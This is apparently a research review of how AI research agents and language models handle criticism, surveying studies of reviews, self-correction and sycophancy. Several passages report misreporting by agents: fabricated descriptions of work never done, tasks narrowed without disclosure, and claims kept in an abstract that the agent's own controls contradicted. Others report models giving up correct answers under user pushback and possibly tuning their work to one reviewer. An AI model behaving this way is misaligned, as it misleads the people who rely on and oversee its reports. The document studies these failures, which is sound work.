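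They were most accurate about the agents' judgement. Ten of the twelve expected the agents to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would not, such as running experiments too small to settle anything, and the other two thought it would depend. Seven named creativity and judgement as the most likely cause of failure. Half correctly predicted that the agent's final self-review would be less critical than the human reviews. The agent gave "Weak Reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright.

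They were too pessimistic about the agents' engineering and honesty. Nine expected at least one agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it could not resolve, but none did. Seven expected selective reporting of results, and six expected fabricated results.

The median respondent also gave the agents a 60% chance of reaching a lower bar, defined in the survey as a novel and defensible answer to the research question or one that impressed the reviewer. Kirgis and colleagues treat the agents as having met this bar because both papers contained minor findings that interested the experts, but the survey's definition requires more than a minor finding. One such finding came from the Personas run, where the agent trained a model on the style of harmful answers without their content, and the model did not go on to behave badly in general.

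### Objections and replies

One objection is that the study is small. It had two research questions and five runs, of which two were trial runs without extended reasoning and one was a later rerun with a different model. If agents changed direction in half of all projects like these, there would still be a one-in-four chance of seeing no change in two runs. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the same failures appeared in all five runs, and they present the results as early evidence. The results show that a capable agent can go through ten bad reviews without changing course, but not how common this is.

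The reviewers were not blinded, either. They knew an AI had written the papers, had their own answers to the same questions, and were coauthors of the study. Africa added a side comment, not intended for the review, that the agent's paper missed the point of the human one. A reviewer who had never seen the original might have been kinder. Kirgis and colleagues answer that the papers were poor by any standard, and the agents' own reviewers never accepted them. The grades matter less for the question of caveats and revisions, because the evidence on how the agents responded comes from the logs.

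Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and accept that this could have influenced the study's design and interpretation. According to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a news report in *Nature*, Kapoor admitted to being an AI sceptic but said the team had tried to give the agents a fair chance, for example by extending the deadline. The team also recruited coauthors with other views, and these coauthors still disagree about why the agents failed.

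Outsiders can check part of this. The team released the expert reviews, the survey answers, and the agent's files and logs for the Personas run. It withheld the detailed logs and the agent's paper from the TabPFN run because the human paper on that question was not yet public in August. The withheld material is the most important evidence, because the TabPFN run is the clearer case of an agent that kept its approach.

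The design may also have pushed the agents towards caveats, because each agent had to produce a paper and could not just report that it had failed. After its six approaches failed, the TabPFN agent still had to publish something, and a null result was the obvious choice. Kirgis and colleagues accept that the rule may have had this effect, but argue that a human researcher would have gone back much earlier, while there was still time to try another approach. The rule probably explains the form of the final paper better than it explains why the agent went 100 hours without trying a new approach.

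Finally, the scaffold may have been at fault. Nature's *AI isn’t ready to research itself* (2026) covered the study on 13 August, and the Chinese version quotes Cong Lu, a co-creator of the AI Scientist. Lu found the work interesting but thought the agents had too few guardrails, and that a more restrictive scaffold like the AI Scientist's would easily have solved some of the problems. Eight of the twelve survey respondents had also thought a stronger scaffold might rescue a failed run, and three were sure it would.

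OpenClaw also had a fault that crashed the session. After the team's repair, it instead started a new session with a short summary of the error and a pointer to the project files. The agent lost everything else in its context, which could include its reading of a review. This happened 14 times in the TabPFN run and five times in the Personas run. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that the resets made a difference, because the two papers had similar flaws. But the TabPFN agent, which had more resets, revised less and got the lower grade. With only two runs, this may be a coincidence, though the resets are hard to rule out as a cause.

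### The rerun on Codex

To test the objection about the scaffold, the team ran the TabPFN question again with GPT-5.6 Sol on Codex, OpenAI's own model and scaffold. The time limit and API budget were the same. If the agent stopped with time and money left, another GPT-5.6 Sol session read the paper and sent back a completed NeurIPS review, and the agent had to continue.

The result was much the same. The new agent ran experiments that were too small, made no original contribution, and submitted a draft with badly formatted figures and no appendices. Its self-reviews were again rejections. It also behaved honestly, recording its hypotheses in advance and reporting a negative finding.

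The GPT-5.6 agent did clearly better in one respect by finding and using a dataset in which a real change had occurred. The Opus agent had worked almost entirely with artificial changes to its data, which was one of the faults the experts minded most.

The GPT-5.6 agent also managed its budget badly, using up its $3,000 in just over two days with almost 100 hours left, whereas the Opus agents left more than half of their credit unspent. For most of that time, it tried one hypothesis after another, and it began to scale up a candidate solution only when most of the money was gone. It used the last few hundred dollars for a couple of rounds of work on the paper.

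The rerun is therefore good evidence that OpenClaw alone did not cause the poor research, but weaker evidence about how agents respond to criticism. By the time this agent had a draft to review, it could no longer afford a new approach, so adding a caveat may have been its only option. The Opus agents still had enough money to change approach. The team also spent less effort tuning the Codex set-up than it had spent on OpenClaw, so the rerun does not rule out Lu's suggestion that a scaffold built for research might do better.

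### Stronger models since the study

Several stronger models have come out since these runs. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because the company had deliberately limited its abilities in advanced AI research. They planned further shadow evaluations with more papers and with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5, all of which now have successors. In August, Kapoor told *Nature* that tests of better models were under way. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) names those two models as the leaders on the capabilities index kept by the research group Epoch AI.

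Other groups have tested newer models on open-ended research, though not on how they respond to reviews. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, after experiments that used thousands of dollars of GPU time.

A test called Into the Unknown, covered by Le Fil IA's *Neuf agents d'IA testés en recherche autonome sur des questions ouvertes* (2026) and by Inc. Russia, addresses caveats more directly. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, 15 open problems from scientists at US national laboratories. None of the 135 resulting papers met all of the scientists' requirements. Inc. Russia reports that one of the most common faults was documenting a problem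 instead of fixing it. In 21 cases an agent narrowed the task without saying so, which is worse than adding a caveat because the reader gets no warning.

The newer agents were also less honest than the two in the shadow evaluations. The judge found breaches of research integrity in 114 of the papers, mostly descriptions of work the agent had never done. GPT-6 Astra had the best record, with no breaches found in 11 of its 15 papers, but it was also the judge. The scientists who checked its verdicts always agreed with it about the direction of the research, and agreed about the quality roughly two-thirds of the time.

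## Counting what criticism changed: five runs from October 2026

Fujimura counted how many separate criticisms the agents accepted in five consecutive runs in October 2026. Nobody kept this count in the shadow evaluations. The records include every criticism and the agent's decision on it, which is enough to calculate how often the agents accepted criticism and how often they changed direction.

The research agent was OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, working in Codex. The critic was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which the agent consulted once per run, before writing its main plan, at a cost of about $2. The reviewer was Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which spent 20 to 73 minutes on each finished draft. Another session of Claude Opus 5.5 started the runs, resumed them after interruptions and passed on the reviews word for word. The agent received no other research advice.

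### What the critic changed

The critic made 21 to 26 points per run about the agent's five best candidate questions. The agent had to mark each point as adopted or not and give a reason. The runs are numbered 014 to 018 because 13 development runs came first.

| Run | Subject of the chosen question | Critic's points | Adopted at least in part | Points on the chosen question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
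| 014 | Detecting yearly changes in tree cover | 26 | 22 (85%) | 9 |
| 015 | The chance that several places are hot at once | 26 | 21 (81%) | 7 |
| 016 | Estimating change in Swiss crop diversity | 23 | 13 (57%) | 7 |
| 017 | Finding small wetlands in satellite data | 23 | 19 (83%) | 6 |
| 018 | Matching wetlands with similar water conditions | 21 | 14 (67%) | 6 |
| Total | | 119 | 89 (75%) | 35 |

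The critic had less influence than the 75% acceptance rate suggests. Only 35 of its 119 points concerned the question the agent went on to study. The other 84 could affect the paper only by changing which candidate the agent chose, and none did. Fujimura doesn't report how many of the 35 the agent adopted, but the totals for each run imply at least nine.

The agent therefore changed direction in none of the five runs. The rules partly explain this, because the agent could not base its choice on the critic's ranking of the candidates or on a new topic the critic proposed. But it could re-score its candidates after the critique, and it had to choose mainly by their total score for impact, novelty, non-obviousness, generality and unpredictability. A serious objection to the leading candidate could have put another one ahead.

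The critic made a real difference within the chosen questions. In run 014, the agent worked with embeddings, lists of numbers that each summarise a year of satellite images of one place. It had planned to judge its method by how smoothly these numbers changed over time, which is a poor measure of whether trees had grown or disappeared. After the critique, it instead counted false alarms and missed changes, adjusting the method on earlier years and testing it on later ones.

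In run 017, the agent began to treat the boundaries in the official wetlands inventory as nearly giving away the answer, and it added a control that chose training points from images alone. These changes count as revisions because they altered the comparison or the outcome the agent measured.

In two runs, however, the reviewer later found a problem much like one the critic had raised and the agent had accepted. Run 015 used weather forecasts, each made up of 50 simulations. The published summaries of these forecasts give each place's chance of exceeding a temperature, but not the chance that several places exceed it together. If two cities each have a 30% chance, the chance that both exceed it could be anything from 0 to 30%. The agent studied how far extra information narrows this range.

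When Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the draft, its main point was that much of the result followed from the exact mathematical properties of a 50-member forecast. The critic said that some narrowing is mathematically guaranteed and so is not a finding, and the agent agreed.

In run 016, the agent had planned to calibrate and validate its method with the same crop map, so any errors in the map would have affected both steps. After the critique, it replaced the map with farmers' own declarations of what they grew. The reviewer then objected that the agent used the declarations both as the truth and as the labels for its audit. The final paper mentions as a limitation that it treats the declarations as perfectly repeatable. The revision was substantial, but the new dataset had part of the same problem.

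### How the agents answered the reviews

The reviewer reran all five drafts and reproduced their numbers. It recommended major revision for four and minor revision for one. Of its 40 findings, one was critical, 25 were moderate and 14 were minor. The agents adopted 29 and partly adopted the other 11, so the acceptance rate is 100% if partial adoption counts and 73% if it does not. The resolution rate is unknown because the system did not review the final versions.

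The leading findings were about interpretation. In run 017, the abstract opened with the largest of four estimates and left out planned conditions that had given different results. The agents responded to such findings by rewriting their abstracts around the answer to the question and adding the omitted conditions.

When an agent responds to a review by adding a result it had omitted, the change is hard to classify as a caveat or a revision. A strict coder would call it a caveat because the agent gathers no new evidence. But the reader gets evidence that the agent had withheld, which is more useful than cautious wording added to the paper's abstract.

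In run 014, the agent tested a correction to its measure of tree-cover change, but the correction did not consistently help. The reviewer's main objection was that there had been little error to correct, so this null result was largely predictable. Better reporting could not fix this problem, because an informative test would have needed data with a larger error to correct, or a different question.

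The two-hour response window was too short for a new study, since even the fastest draft had taken about six and a half hours of active work. But the agents submitted their final versions after 42 to 75 minutes, so each had at least 45 minutes left, enough for another full-length experiment.

Fujimura already knew that answers could be predictable, because reviews of the development runs most often led with the finding that the main result followed from definitions or from how the data were produced. Fujimura therefore told the agent to check every candidate question for this problem and to revise or discard those that failed. A similar objection still led the reviews of runs 014 and 015. The agent did the check itself, and nothing in the system enforced it.

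### Run 018: when weakening the claim was right

The question in run 018 was whether satellite embeddings help match wetlands with similar water regimes (how often and how long water covers the ground). Public data on terrain, surface water and drainage already allow some matching. Prompted by the critic, the agent made its main comparison between a strong baseline built from those data and the same baseline with embeddings added.

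The agent also planned control tests. One shuffled the embeddings so they no longer matched their locations, and another repeated the analysis with different random seeds, the numbers that set a program's random choices. If these controls change the result as much as the real embeddings do, the improvement can't be credited to information about the wetlands. Before seeing any results, the agent wrote a rule for when it would have to qualify its claim.

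The controls produced changes as large as those from the real embeddings, but the agent's draft still presented the improvement in its abstract without applying the rule. The reviewer rated this as critical, the only such finding in the five runs. The reviewer also refitted the main model and six control models and got exactly the predictions that the agent had stored, so a calculation error did not cause the problem.

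The agent withdrew the claim. It wrote in its final paper that "an increment attributable to the embeddings was not established" and explained that the shuffled embeddings had done about as well.

The agent left the data, experiment and analysis unchanged, so its response was strictly a caveat. This was still the right response because the agent had already run the test that could answer the objection, and the result contradicted its claim. A larger study might have found a small real benefit, but the agent didn't need one to stop claiming a benefit it had not shown. It also changed its statement of the main result, not just the limitations section.

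The reviewer could catch the broken rule because it had the agent's plans as well as the paper.

### How far the counts can be trusted

The acceptance rates depend on the agent's own labels, and Fujimura did not have a second person code the responses. The Claude session that managed the runs also drafted Fujimura's paper from the records, although a script generated the numbers in the tables. Fujimura released the reviews and responses, so others can recode them.

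The first of the five runs was originally a pilot. Fujimura decided to count it after seeing the results of three later runs, and then cancelled the last planned run. The paper discloses this as a departure from the registered plan. Including the pilot makes little difference to the acceptance rate for the critic's points, which is 72% without it.

A larger gap is that Fujimura did no control runs without the critic or the reviewer. Given more time, the agents might have improved some of their comparisons and abstracts anyway.

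Two outside models, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder, provide the only independent judgement of the final papers. Each reviewed every paper twice, without access to the code or records.

| Average mark | Gemini 4 Argon | Muse Wonder |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness (out of 5) | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| Novelty (out of 5) | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Generality (out of 5) | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Clarity (out of 5) | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Overall (out of 10) | 5.4 | 4.1 |

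Gemini rated all five papers good enough for a workshop, while Muse's reviews were less certain about most of them. Neither model clearly recommended any of the papers for the main track of a top venue. Claude Opus 5.5 had also given the drafts low marks for novelty, generality and clarity.

In 19 of the 20 outside reviews, the model judged the paper's main answer to be partly predictable from the study's design. Muse gave "reject" verdicts only to runs 014 and 015, and Claude had made much the same objection to the drafts of both. This is weak evidence that the revisions did not remove the problem, because the outside models never saw the drafts and Gemini gave run 015 its highest marks.

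### Counts from other systems

Other systems from late 2026 fill some of these gaps. In *AppliedScientist*, Vats, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had an agent revise 30 papers that people had submitted to ICLR, of which 25 had been rejected and five were borderline acceptances. The agent could change the code, run experiments and rewrite the text over five rounds. After each round, an AI reviewer with no memory of earlier versions assessed the new manuscript.

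The agent resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution, such as missing baselines or unclear writing, but only 2 of 18 weaknesses in the idea, such as a lack of novelty. The second figure is low partly because the agent had to keep the paper's central contribution and record as unresolved any concern that would require replacing it. The objections were mostly sound. Fourteen of those left in the last round cited specific earlier work, and Vats and colleagues confirmed that all 23 cited papers existed and supported the criticism.

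They also ran the comparison that Fujimura's study lacks, giving the same agent, with the same tools, a fixed instruction in every round to criticise its own paper. By the AI reviewer's scores, it improved much less than the agent that received fresh reviews. But the agent with fresh reviews also saw the reviewer's scores, so it may have learned to score well with this particular reviewer.

When scored by the Stanford tool, whose reviews the agent never saw, papers gained an average of 0.65 points from the original to their best version, compared with 1.16 points when scored by the system's own reviewer. Choosing the best version afterwards inflates both figures. Vats and colleagues list their own reviewer's scores for ten randomly selected papers. The last version scored higher than the original for five, the same for four and lower for one.

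*An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) used agents to re-analyse 324 finance papers under many defensible combinations of analysis choices. An auditing agent checked the code for each paper, recalculated three randomly chosen estimates and graded the problems it found. Critical problems made the estimates unreliable, while serious ones affected some estimates or their interpretation. Another agent then made the repairs in a fresh session.

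The first audits produced 67 critical and 371 serious findings. After 535 audits in total, no critical findings remained open, but 108 serious ones did, including 14 that could change the estimates. No critical findings remained because a paper couldn't pass with one open. If its agents ran out of attempts, that stage started again in a new session. For serious findings, the repair agent could write a rebuttal with evidence instead of making a fix. From the second audit on, serious findings went back for repair only if the same audit also found a critical one.

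A separate check of the data had a looser rule, which allowed the work to continue after two reviews even if gaps remained. The first review found 576 fixable gaps between the rebuilt samples and the papers' descriptions, and 167 gaps remained after the second.

| Source of the criticism | Findings | Accepted | Resolved | Changed direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fujimura, critic | 119 | 89 (75%) | Not measured | 0 of 5 reviews |
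| Fujimura, reviewer | 40 | 40 (100%), 11 of them in part | Not measured | 0 of 5 reviews |
| Vats and colleagues, execution | 150 | Not reported | 128 (85%) | Not allowed |
| Vats and colleagues, idea | 18 | Not reported | 2 (11%) | Not allowed |
| Gao and Xiao, critical | 67 in the first audits | Repair required | None open at the end | Not applicable |
| Gao and Xiao, serious | 371 in the first audits | Repair or rebuttal required | 108 open at the end, some possibly new | Not applicable |

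The rules for what an agent had to fix and what it could leave alone differed between systems, so the rows are not a ranking of the agents. Gao and Xiao's agents, for example, had no question of their own to abandon.

*ScientistTwo* (2026) describes a system whose rules call for changing the underlying idea if its meta-reviewer, an agent that reads both the revised paper and the review, finds a critical weakness in the method or the evidence. The system compares the new results with its previous best, then repeats the follow-up experiments, the writing and the review. A high rate of changed direction in such a system would partly reflect the scaffold's rules.

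## Testing with criticism known to be right or wrong

Long runs show what an agent did after a review, but not how well it corrects itself, partly because nobody knows the right answer to an open research question. When an agent rejects a reviewer's finding, it may be stubborn or right, and the log often doesn't show which.

The other problem is that the agent might have fixed the fault without the criticism. In the shadow evaluations, the Personas agent overturned its own main claim with a test it had chosen to run. If a reviewer had asked for that test first, the log would have looked as if the review had prompted the correction.

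A tester can avoid both problems by using tasks with known answers and controlling the criticism. Correct criticism shows how often the agent fixes a real error, and mistaken criticism shows how often it abandons a right answer. Running the same task with and without criticism shows what the criticism contributed. Most of the published tests use short questions rather than research projects, so their designs can be reused for long runs, but their results may not hold there.

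### Correct criticism

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models such as GPT-4 review their own answers to reasoning problems and then answer again, without outside help. The models often failed to improve, and sometimes did worse because they replaced right answers with wrong ones. Some earlier studies had reported gains, but they used the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising, which kept it from changing answers that were already right.

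In *FEEDBACK FRICTION*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how well models use good feedback, under conditions that strongly favoured them. A solver model answers a question. If the answer is wrong, a feedback model receives the question, all the earlier attempts, the correct answer and, for some tasks, a full worked solution. It explains what went wrong without revealing the answer, and a filter masks the answer if it appears. The solver then sees the whole history and tries again, for up to ten rounds.

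The feedback came in three grades.

| Feedback | Written by | What the solver learns |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | A fixed message | Only that the answer is wrong |
| Self-generated | The solver model, with access to the correct answer | Which step is wrong and how to proceed |
| Strong-model | GPT-4.1 mini, with the same access | Which step is wrong and how to proceed |

The solvers were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking, and three Llama models from Meta. They worked on nine tasks, including AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong school students, and GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

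Jiang and colleagues compared the grades of feedback only on the Llama models, because of the cost. Compared with binary feedback, feedback from a strong model raised final scores by 27 to 33 percentage points on AIME and by 7 to 13 points on GPQA.

The GPQA scores also show how often a solver repeated wrong answers. Each question has four options, so a solver that never repeated a choice would need at most four attempts, even if it learned only that each attempt was wrong. Llama 4 Maverick had ten rounds of binary feedback and still finished at about 86%, so on roughly one question in seven it must have kept returning to options already marked wrong. Jiang and colleagues saw the same pattern in their multiple-choice tasks generally, with models often staying on one or two options throughout.

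Jiang and colleagues compared the solvers with a target accuracy, the score a solver would reach if it used all the feedback it received. The target can be below 100% because some feedback is wrong or too vague to help. Suppose a solver gets 80 of 100 questions right after the last round. If it received clear, accurate feedback on 15 of the remaining 20 and poor feedback on the other five, its target is 95% and it has fallen 15 points short.

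Every solver levelled off below its target, usually after two to four rounds of rapid improvement. Even the best models ended 15 to 25 points short on AIME (about five to seven of its 30 problems) and 3 to 8 points short on GPQA.

The hardest task for the solvers was multiplying five-digit numbers in base 16. The feedback included the intermediate products and masked only the final sum, yet no model got more than 20% right after ten rounds. Both Claude models became nearly perfect at decimal five-digit multiplication, so the unfamiliar number system was probably the problem, although the feedback model also made mistakes in base 16.

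Jiang and colleagues then examined why some questions remained unsolved. They had another model, o4-mini, categorize the two Claude solvers' remaining errors, and its labels matched those of human annotators in 96% of a sample.

| Task | Solver | Did not use good feedback | Poor feedback | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Claude 3.7 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | Claude 3.7, extended thinking | 100% | 0% | 0% |
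| GPQA | Claude 3.7 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPQA | Claude 3.7, extended thinking | 85.7% | 14.3% | 0% |
| TriviaQA | Claude 3.7 | 72.4% | 25.0% | 2.6% |
| TriviaQA | Claude 3.7, extended thinking | 71.7% | 28.3% | 0% |
| MMLU Pro | Claude 3.7 | 64.6% | 28.0% | 7.4% |
| MMLU Pro | Claude 3.7, extended thinking | 62.8% | 30.8% | 6.4% |

The percentages for AIME and GPQA look more precise than they are, because few questions remained by the last round. For example, 85.7% is six out of seven.

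A model that doesn't use feedback may also be unable to use it, and the two cases are hard to distinguish. In one of the paper's examples of resistance, Llama 4 Scout was asked which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution and chose wheat. The feedback was to review the history and look for the crop that came earliest. It didn't name a crop, and Scout chose wheat again in almost the same words. Repeating an option that it knew was wrong is clearly a failure to use the feedback. But if Scout didn't know the right crop, this feedback could not have supplied it.

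The evidence did not support several explanations for the resistance. Solvers were no more resistant on familiar subjects, as measured by views of the matching Wikipedia pages. They were also not consistently more resistant on problems that required more complex reasoning, since Llama 4 Scout improved more on six-digit multiplication than on five-digit. The three Llama models had few unsolvable questions in common. Of the 29 GPQA questions that at least one of them never solved, only two went unsolved by all three.

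The evidence on confidence depends on how one measures it. An earlier version of the paper used the probability that the model gave to each token (a word or part of a word) in its first answer. For an answer of T tokens, the confidence was

exp[(1/T) × Σ log pₜ]

where pₜ is the probability of token t given everything before it. This predicted whether the first answer was right but not how much the model would improve. In the published version, Jiang and colleagues used semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers differ in meaning when it answers the same question many times. By this measure, confident answers did resist correction. The second measure is probably the more relevant one, because a model can be unsure of its wording while always reaching the same conclusion.

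Jiang and colleagues also tried to force more variety in the solver's answers. Making its output more random in each round helped little. Drawing 25 answers at a time and discarding those that had already failed worked better. The Llama models still fell short of their targets, so repetition was only part of the problem.

Newer models have replaced all of these solvers and would answer many of the questions easily, so the size of the gaps is weak evidence about current agents. Repeating the test today would require harder tasks, preferably with open-ended answers so that an agent can't succeed by working through a list of options.

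Another limitation is that the loop sends only wrong answers back for another try, so the score can never fall. It can therefore show that a model fails to use good criticism, but not that criticism makes a model worse.

### The same task with and without criticism

An agent that fixes nine out of ten faults after a review could have fixed most of them just because it had a second chance to look at its work. To find out how much the review helped, a tester has to give the agent the same second chance without the review.

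Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, ran such a test on answers to individual requests. They took 500 difficult requests about software, mathematics and logic, each with an answer from a strong model, and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash plant a fault in every answer in four different ways. In one example, Gemini removed the condition from a database command meant to delete only inactive accounts, so the command would delete every user. Gemini and a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then each tried to improve the faulty answers, once with a comment a user might have made and once without.

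They repeated the comparison on 1,000 real cases in which a user had objected to an answer. A model first removed objections that reflected personal preference rather than a fault in the answer, such as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan.

| Faults | Model making the repair | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% | 9.3 points |
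| Planted | Qwen3-8B, a small model | 42.7% | 77.9% | 35.2 points |
| Real | Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 19 points |
| Real | Qwen3-8B, a small model | 26% | 53% | 27 points |

In both conditions, the model started from the same answer and was told to improve it, so the difference between them measures what the content of the feedback added to a second attempt. On the real cases, the larger model fixed 89% with feedback and 70% without it, so most of the 89% was not due to feedback.

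Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the small model benefited more from feedback. It gained more points, but it also had more faults left to fix. Without feedback, Gemini left 30% of the real cases unresolved and the small model left 74%. Feedback reduced Gemini's share by 19 points, or almost two-thirds, and the small model's by 27 points, or a little over a third. By this measure, Gemini, the larger model, made better use of the feedback, so both rates are worth reporting as well as the difference.

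The figures for real conversations are rough. A judge model decided whether each new answer had dealt with the user's comment, and it agreed only weakly with a human annotator (kappa 0.24). For planted faults, where the fault was known, kappa was 0.81. The results for planted faults show the same pattern as those for real conversations, which makes the overall finding more credible.

In the real cases, the judge also could not confirm that the user was right, so a model that followed a mistaken comment would have counted as a success.

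Don-Yehiya and colleagues also had the judge pick the better of the two new answers. On the real data, when only the answer written with feedback had resolved the issue, the judge preferred it in 34% of Gemini's cases and 54% of the small model's. A test of self-correction should therefore check whether the specific fault is gone rather than which version is better overall.

For a research agent, the cleanest way to run this comparison is to copy its files and context just before the review arrives. One copy then gets the review, and the other gets a neutral instruction to improve the work. Both need the same amount of time and money, or the comparison will partly measure the effect of a larger budget. Vats and colleagues ran a similar comparison of self-criticism with fresh reviews, but they judged the outcome by reviewers' scores. If they had planted faults in the work, they could have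 counted how many were repaired.

### Mistaken criticism

An agent that accepts every objection will score very well on a test where all the objections are correct. Testing whether an agent weighs criticism or simply gives in requires criticising correct work and counting how often the agent abandons it.

Researchers at University College London did something similar for UNESCO. Their report, *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, came out in November 2026 at the COP31 climate summit. They asked 15 models questions about climate science and then disputed the correct answers. According to IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims*, the models answered simple questions correctly about 90% of the time, but their accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points when users kept disagreeing. If those figures refer to the same questions, the models abandoned more than a third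 of their right answers.

IBTimes UK and UA.News' *UNESCO study finds AI vulnerable to climate misinformation* both report that eight in ten of the models' changes from a right answer to a wrong one came at the user's first objection. Hindustan Times' *Most AI models abandon climate facts at 1st sign of user pushback* instead reports that models gave up the facts eight out of ten times when users mildly disagreed. That is hard to reconcile with the other figures, because losing 80% of the right answers would have cut accuracy by about 72 points.

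Illingworth (2026), in *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist*, notes that the report gives an average for this experiment but no results by model. Illingworth tried the same three kinds of pressure (plain disagreement, a false claim to be an expert, and invented evidence) on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in 27 conversations. All three kept their answers after the first objection. Claude and Gemini began each reply by repeating that the claim was false. The free version of ChatGPT stopped calling it false in five of nine conversations, four of them after the user claimed to be a climate scientist.

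This test is too small to rank the products, but it suggests that a reviewer's apparent authority matters. Tone may matter too. Daniel Khashabi, who worked on *FEEDBACK FRICTION*, told the Associated Press (2026) that "the more emphatic you are, the more sycophantic the model is." A sycophantic model tends to agree with or flatter its user. Reviews of research papers often sound expert and emphatic, so a tester should vary apparent authority and tone separately from the content of the criticism.

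Some measures of sycophancy don't show whether an agent gives up correct work. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This measures approval, and a model could approve of users' actions too often but still defend a correct calculation.

The same model could plausibly resist correct feedback and also yield to mistaken objections, because agreeing is easier than solving a problem. Jiang and colleagues' solvers, which resisted correct feedback, had to find a new answer themselves. In the climate test, where models yielded to mistaken objections, the user supplied the new answer and the model only had to agree. A research agent that gets a negative review can likewise agree by adding a caveat.

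Research agents have an advantage over a chatbot defending a fact from memory because they can rerun the analysis. If a reviewer wrongly alleges that test data leaked into the training set, the agent can compare the two sets and reply that they share no records. The best response to mistaken criticism is usually to check it and then explain why no change is needed. An agent that keeps its result but adds an unnecessary caveat has partly given in, and a tester should count that separately from a withdrawn result.

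### When criticism costs more than it gains

Criticism helps on balance only if the agent repairs more work than it spoils. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, express this in a short formula. They ran agents on the same tasks with and without a critic, a small model that predicted during a run whether the agent was about to fail. Three rates describe the outcome:

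- p, the failure rate, is the share of tasks on which the agent fails without the critic.
- r, the recovery rate, is the share of those failures that become successes with the critic.
- d, the disruption rate, is the share of the agent's successes that become failures with the critic.

Recoveries make up p·r of all tasks, and disruptions make up (1 − p)·d. The change in the success rate is therefore

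net gain = p·r − (1 − p)·d

The net gain is zero when p·r = (1 − p)·d, which gives a break-even failure rate of

p* = d / (r + d)

Suppose criticism leads an agent to fix 30% of its failures and spoil 10% of its successes. Criticism then helps only if the agent would otherwise fail on more than 0.10 / (0.30 + 0.10) = 25% of its tasks.

| Failure rate without criticism | Recovered, per 100 tasks | Disrupted, per 100 tasks | Net gain |
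|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 9 | −6 |
| 25% | 7.5 | 7.5 | 0 |
| 50% | 15 | 5 | +10 |
| 80% | 24 | 2 | +22 |

The same reviewer could improve a weak agent's work and damage a strong agent's, even if both respond to criticism in the same way, because more of the strong agent's work is already right.

Vasudev and colleagues tested a critic that predicted whether an agent's run would fail. Given one run that would fail and one that would succeed, it could tell which was which about 94% of the time. When it predicted a failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On questions that required combining facts from several sources, this cut MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64% to between 35% and 39%, while GLM-4.7's fell by at most about 4 percentage points.

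A pilot with simulated household chores had the opposite result. The agent there, Qwen-3-8B, failed on 89.3% of attempts without the critic. The critic rescued about 12% of the failures and disrupted about 56% of the successes, so the break-even failure rate was 0.56 / 0.68, or 82%. Because the agent failed more often than that, the formula predicts a gain:

0.893 × 0.12 − 0.107 × 0.56 ≈ 0.047

That matches the 4.7 points Vasudev and colleagues measured in the pilot when the system undid the agent's last action. In the full test of 202 tasks, the best gain for this agent was 2.8 points.

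The match is partly arithmetic, because the rates and the gain come from the same runs. The pilot's disruption rate is also very uncertain, because the critic had few successes to disrupt. The figures fit 50 tasks run three times each, with 16 successes in 150 attempts, and nine of those successes turned into failures.

More detailed criticism did not reliably help. Vasudev and colleagues replaced the standard warning with an explanation of the problem, written by the agent's own model. On the multi-source questions, this raised Qwen-3-8B's success rate from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below the 57% it achieved without criticism. MiniMax-M2.1's rate fell further, from 36.7% to 24.7%. Even a perfect critic, interrupting only runs that were going to fail, would have raised success rates by just 4 to 8 points.

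These interruptions came in the middle of short tasks. On the multi-source questions, nearly all of the harm came in the first two steps, when the agent already had the right answer. A review of a finished draft may be less disruptive because it doesn't interrupt the work, although an agent can also damage correct passages when it revises a long text.

Chance inflates both the recovery rate r and the disruption rate d. Suppose an agent succeeds on any task half the time and ignores the critic. Comparing two runs would still show r and d at about 50% each. The net gain would average zero, so it is the safer number to report. Repeating the runs without criticism shows how much of each rate is due to chance.

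Don-Yehiya and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of the same trade-off for written feedback. Gemini resolved 215 of the real cases only when it had the feedback, and its overall rate rose by 19 points, or about 190 cases out of 1,000. If both figures cover the same cases, it resolved about 25 only without feedback, a disruption rate of about 4%. The judge's mistakes could explain much of that rate. But nearly all of the feedback was presumably sincere and much of it correct, so the estimate is weak evidence of how Gemini would respond to a bad reviewer.

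For a review of finished work, it helps to split both rates into a part that depends on the reviewer and a part that depends on the agent. Here p is the share of studies whose main result is wrong when the review arrives, and r and d are the changes that the review causes compared with a second attempt without one. Then

r = h·c and d = f·y

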